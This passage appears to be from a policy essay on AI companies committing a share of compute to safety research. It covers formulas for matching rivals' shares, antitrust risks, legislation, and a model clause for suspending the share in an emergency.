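A company that fears losing ground can make a higher share conditional on its rivals matching it. Zvi argues that a company whose commitment depends on others should say so. The company also has to specify what counts as matching and who decides.

Rivals first need a common definition of safety compute and an auditor they all trust. Dean and Larsen hope their proposed disclosures would let competitors believe a company's claim that it is slowing down, and that companies might then follow one another's example. Amodei expects voluntary standards to work better if outside evaluators work permanently inside each company, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

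The promise also needs a formula for when rivals only partly match it. Suppose a company promises 5 percent whatever happens, and up to 15 percent if three named rivals do the same. The rivals report 12, 12 and 3 percent. If the company matches the lowest figure, one rival's low share cuts its own to the 5 percent minimum. If it matches the median (the middle figure), its share is 12 percent, though the median would also be low if two of the three rivals reported low figures.

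If all four companies are at 5 percent and each promises only to match the others, none will move first. Each could instead promise to set its share two points above the median of its rivals' latest shares, up to 15 percent. All four would then reach 15 percent after five quarters. If one refused to take part and stayed at 5 percent, the other three would still reach 15. If two refused, the remaining two would stop at 7 percent and lose little.

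American competition law may be an obstacle to a matching safety share. In *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, the Center for AI Safety reports that a lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to reduce the quality of their products and slow their improvement. Amodei has said that companies would need a narrow government waiver to discuss pacing. The accord says its signatories will meet regularly to set safety standards. The center thinks this might serve as such a waiver, but a voluntary document is a weak defense in court. A matching safety share is probably easier to defend than a joint limit on capability research, because each company can still improve its products as fast as its remaining compute allows. But the formula ties the companies closely together, so they should get legal approval before adopting it.

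A law would bind all American developers and make most of these commitments unnecessary. Amodei's November essay proposes legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves, but such a law wouldn't bind foreign rivals. AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because the American models they could steal or use to train their own would be less capable. If so, acting first would be less of a disadvantage, but China could still gain ground.

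### An escape clause

If leaders can never suspend the share, a bad quarter might bankrupt the company, but a share they can suspend at will is not a commitment. The following clause illustrates a middle option. It assumes the company has independent trustees and uses the earlier definitions of safety compute and total compute.

> The developer will use at least 10 percent of its total compute each quarter as safety compute. Four-fifths of the directors may lower this to 5 percent for up to 90 days if they find in writing that the developer would otherwise be unable to pay its debts, or that it needs the chips to contain an incident that is already causing serious harm. A competitor's progress does not justify a reduction. The reduction begins when the developer publishes the finding, and ends after seven days unless the trustees confirm that the evidence supports the finding. After 90 days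 at most, the share automatically returns to 10 percent. Over the next two quarters, the developer will add back the percentage points it missed. It may not use this clause again for two years.

Suppose a new chief executive wants the safety team's chips for a launch in six weeks. She can't suspend the team's share herself, and a launch is not one of the grounds for suspending it. She would have to persuade four-fifths of the directors to sign and publish a claim that the company was about to run out of money, which could frighten its lenders. The trustees could then end the suspension within a week. If the company really were running out of money, the same directors could suspend the share on the day they found out.

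The grounds are narrow because directors can argue for almost anything under a phrase like "competitive necessity". If the company needs protection from careless rivals, that protection should come from a matching formula and an auditor's figures, which don't depend on the directors' opinion of the competition.

The company returns compute to safety in percentage points rather than units because its supply of chips is growing. Suppose it has 1,000 units of compute in the quarter when it suspends the share, and takes 50 of them, or 5 percentage points, from safety. If compute doubles every six months, it will have about 1,414 units in the next quarter and 2,000 in the one after. Returning 50 units would take only 1.5 percent of the compute in those two quarters, so the company would give up little by delaying safety work. Returning 2.5 points in each quarter instead gives safety researchers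 about 85 units. If Gan is right that early research is worth more, the extra 35 units fairly make up for the wait.

The clause doesn't cover a safety team that has run out of useful experiments, because that isn't an emergency. The company could offer the spare compute to outside researchers chosen by the trustees. If they couldn't use it well either, the share would be too high, and the company should seek a permanent reduction through the ordinary amendment procedure, with the auditor's reports as evidence.
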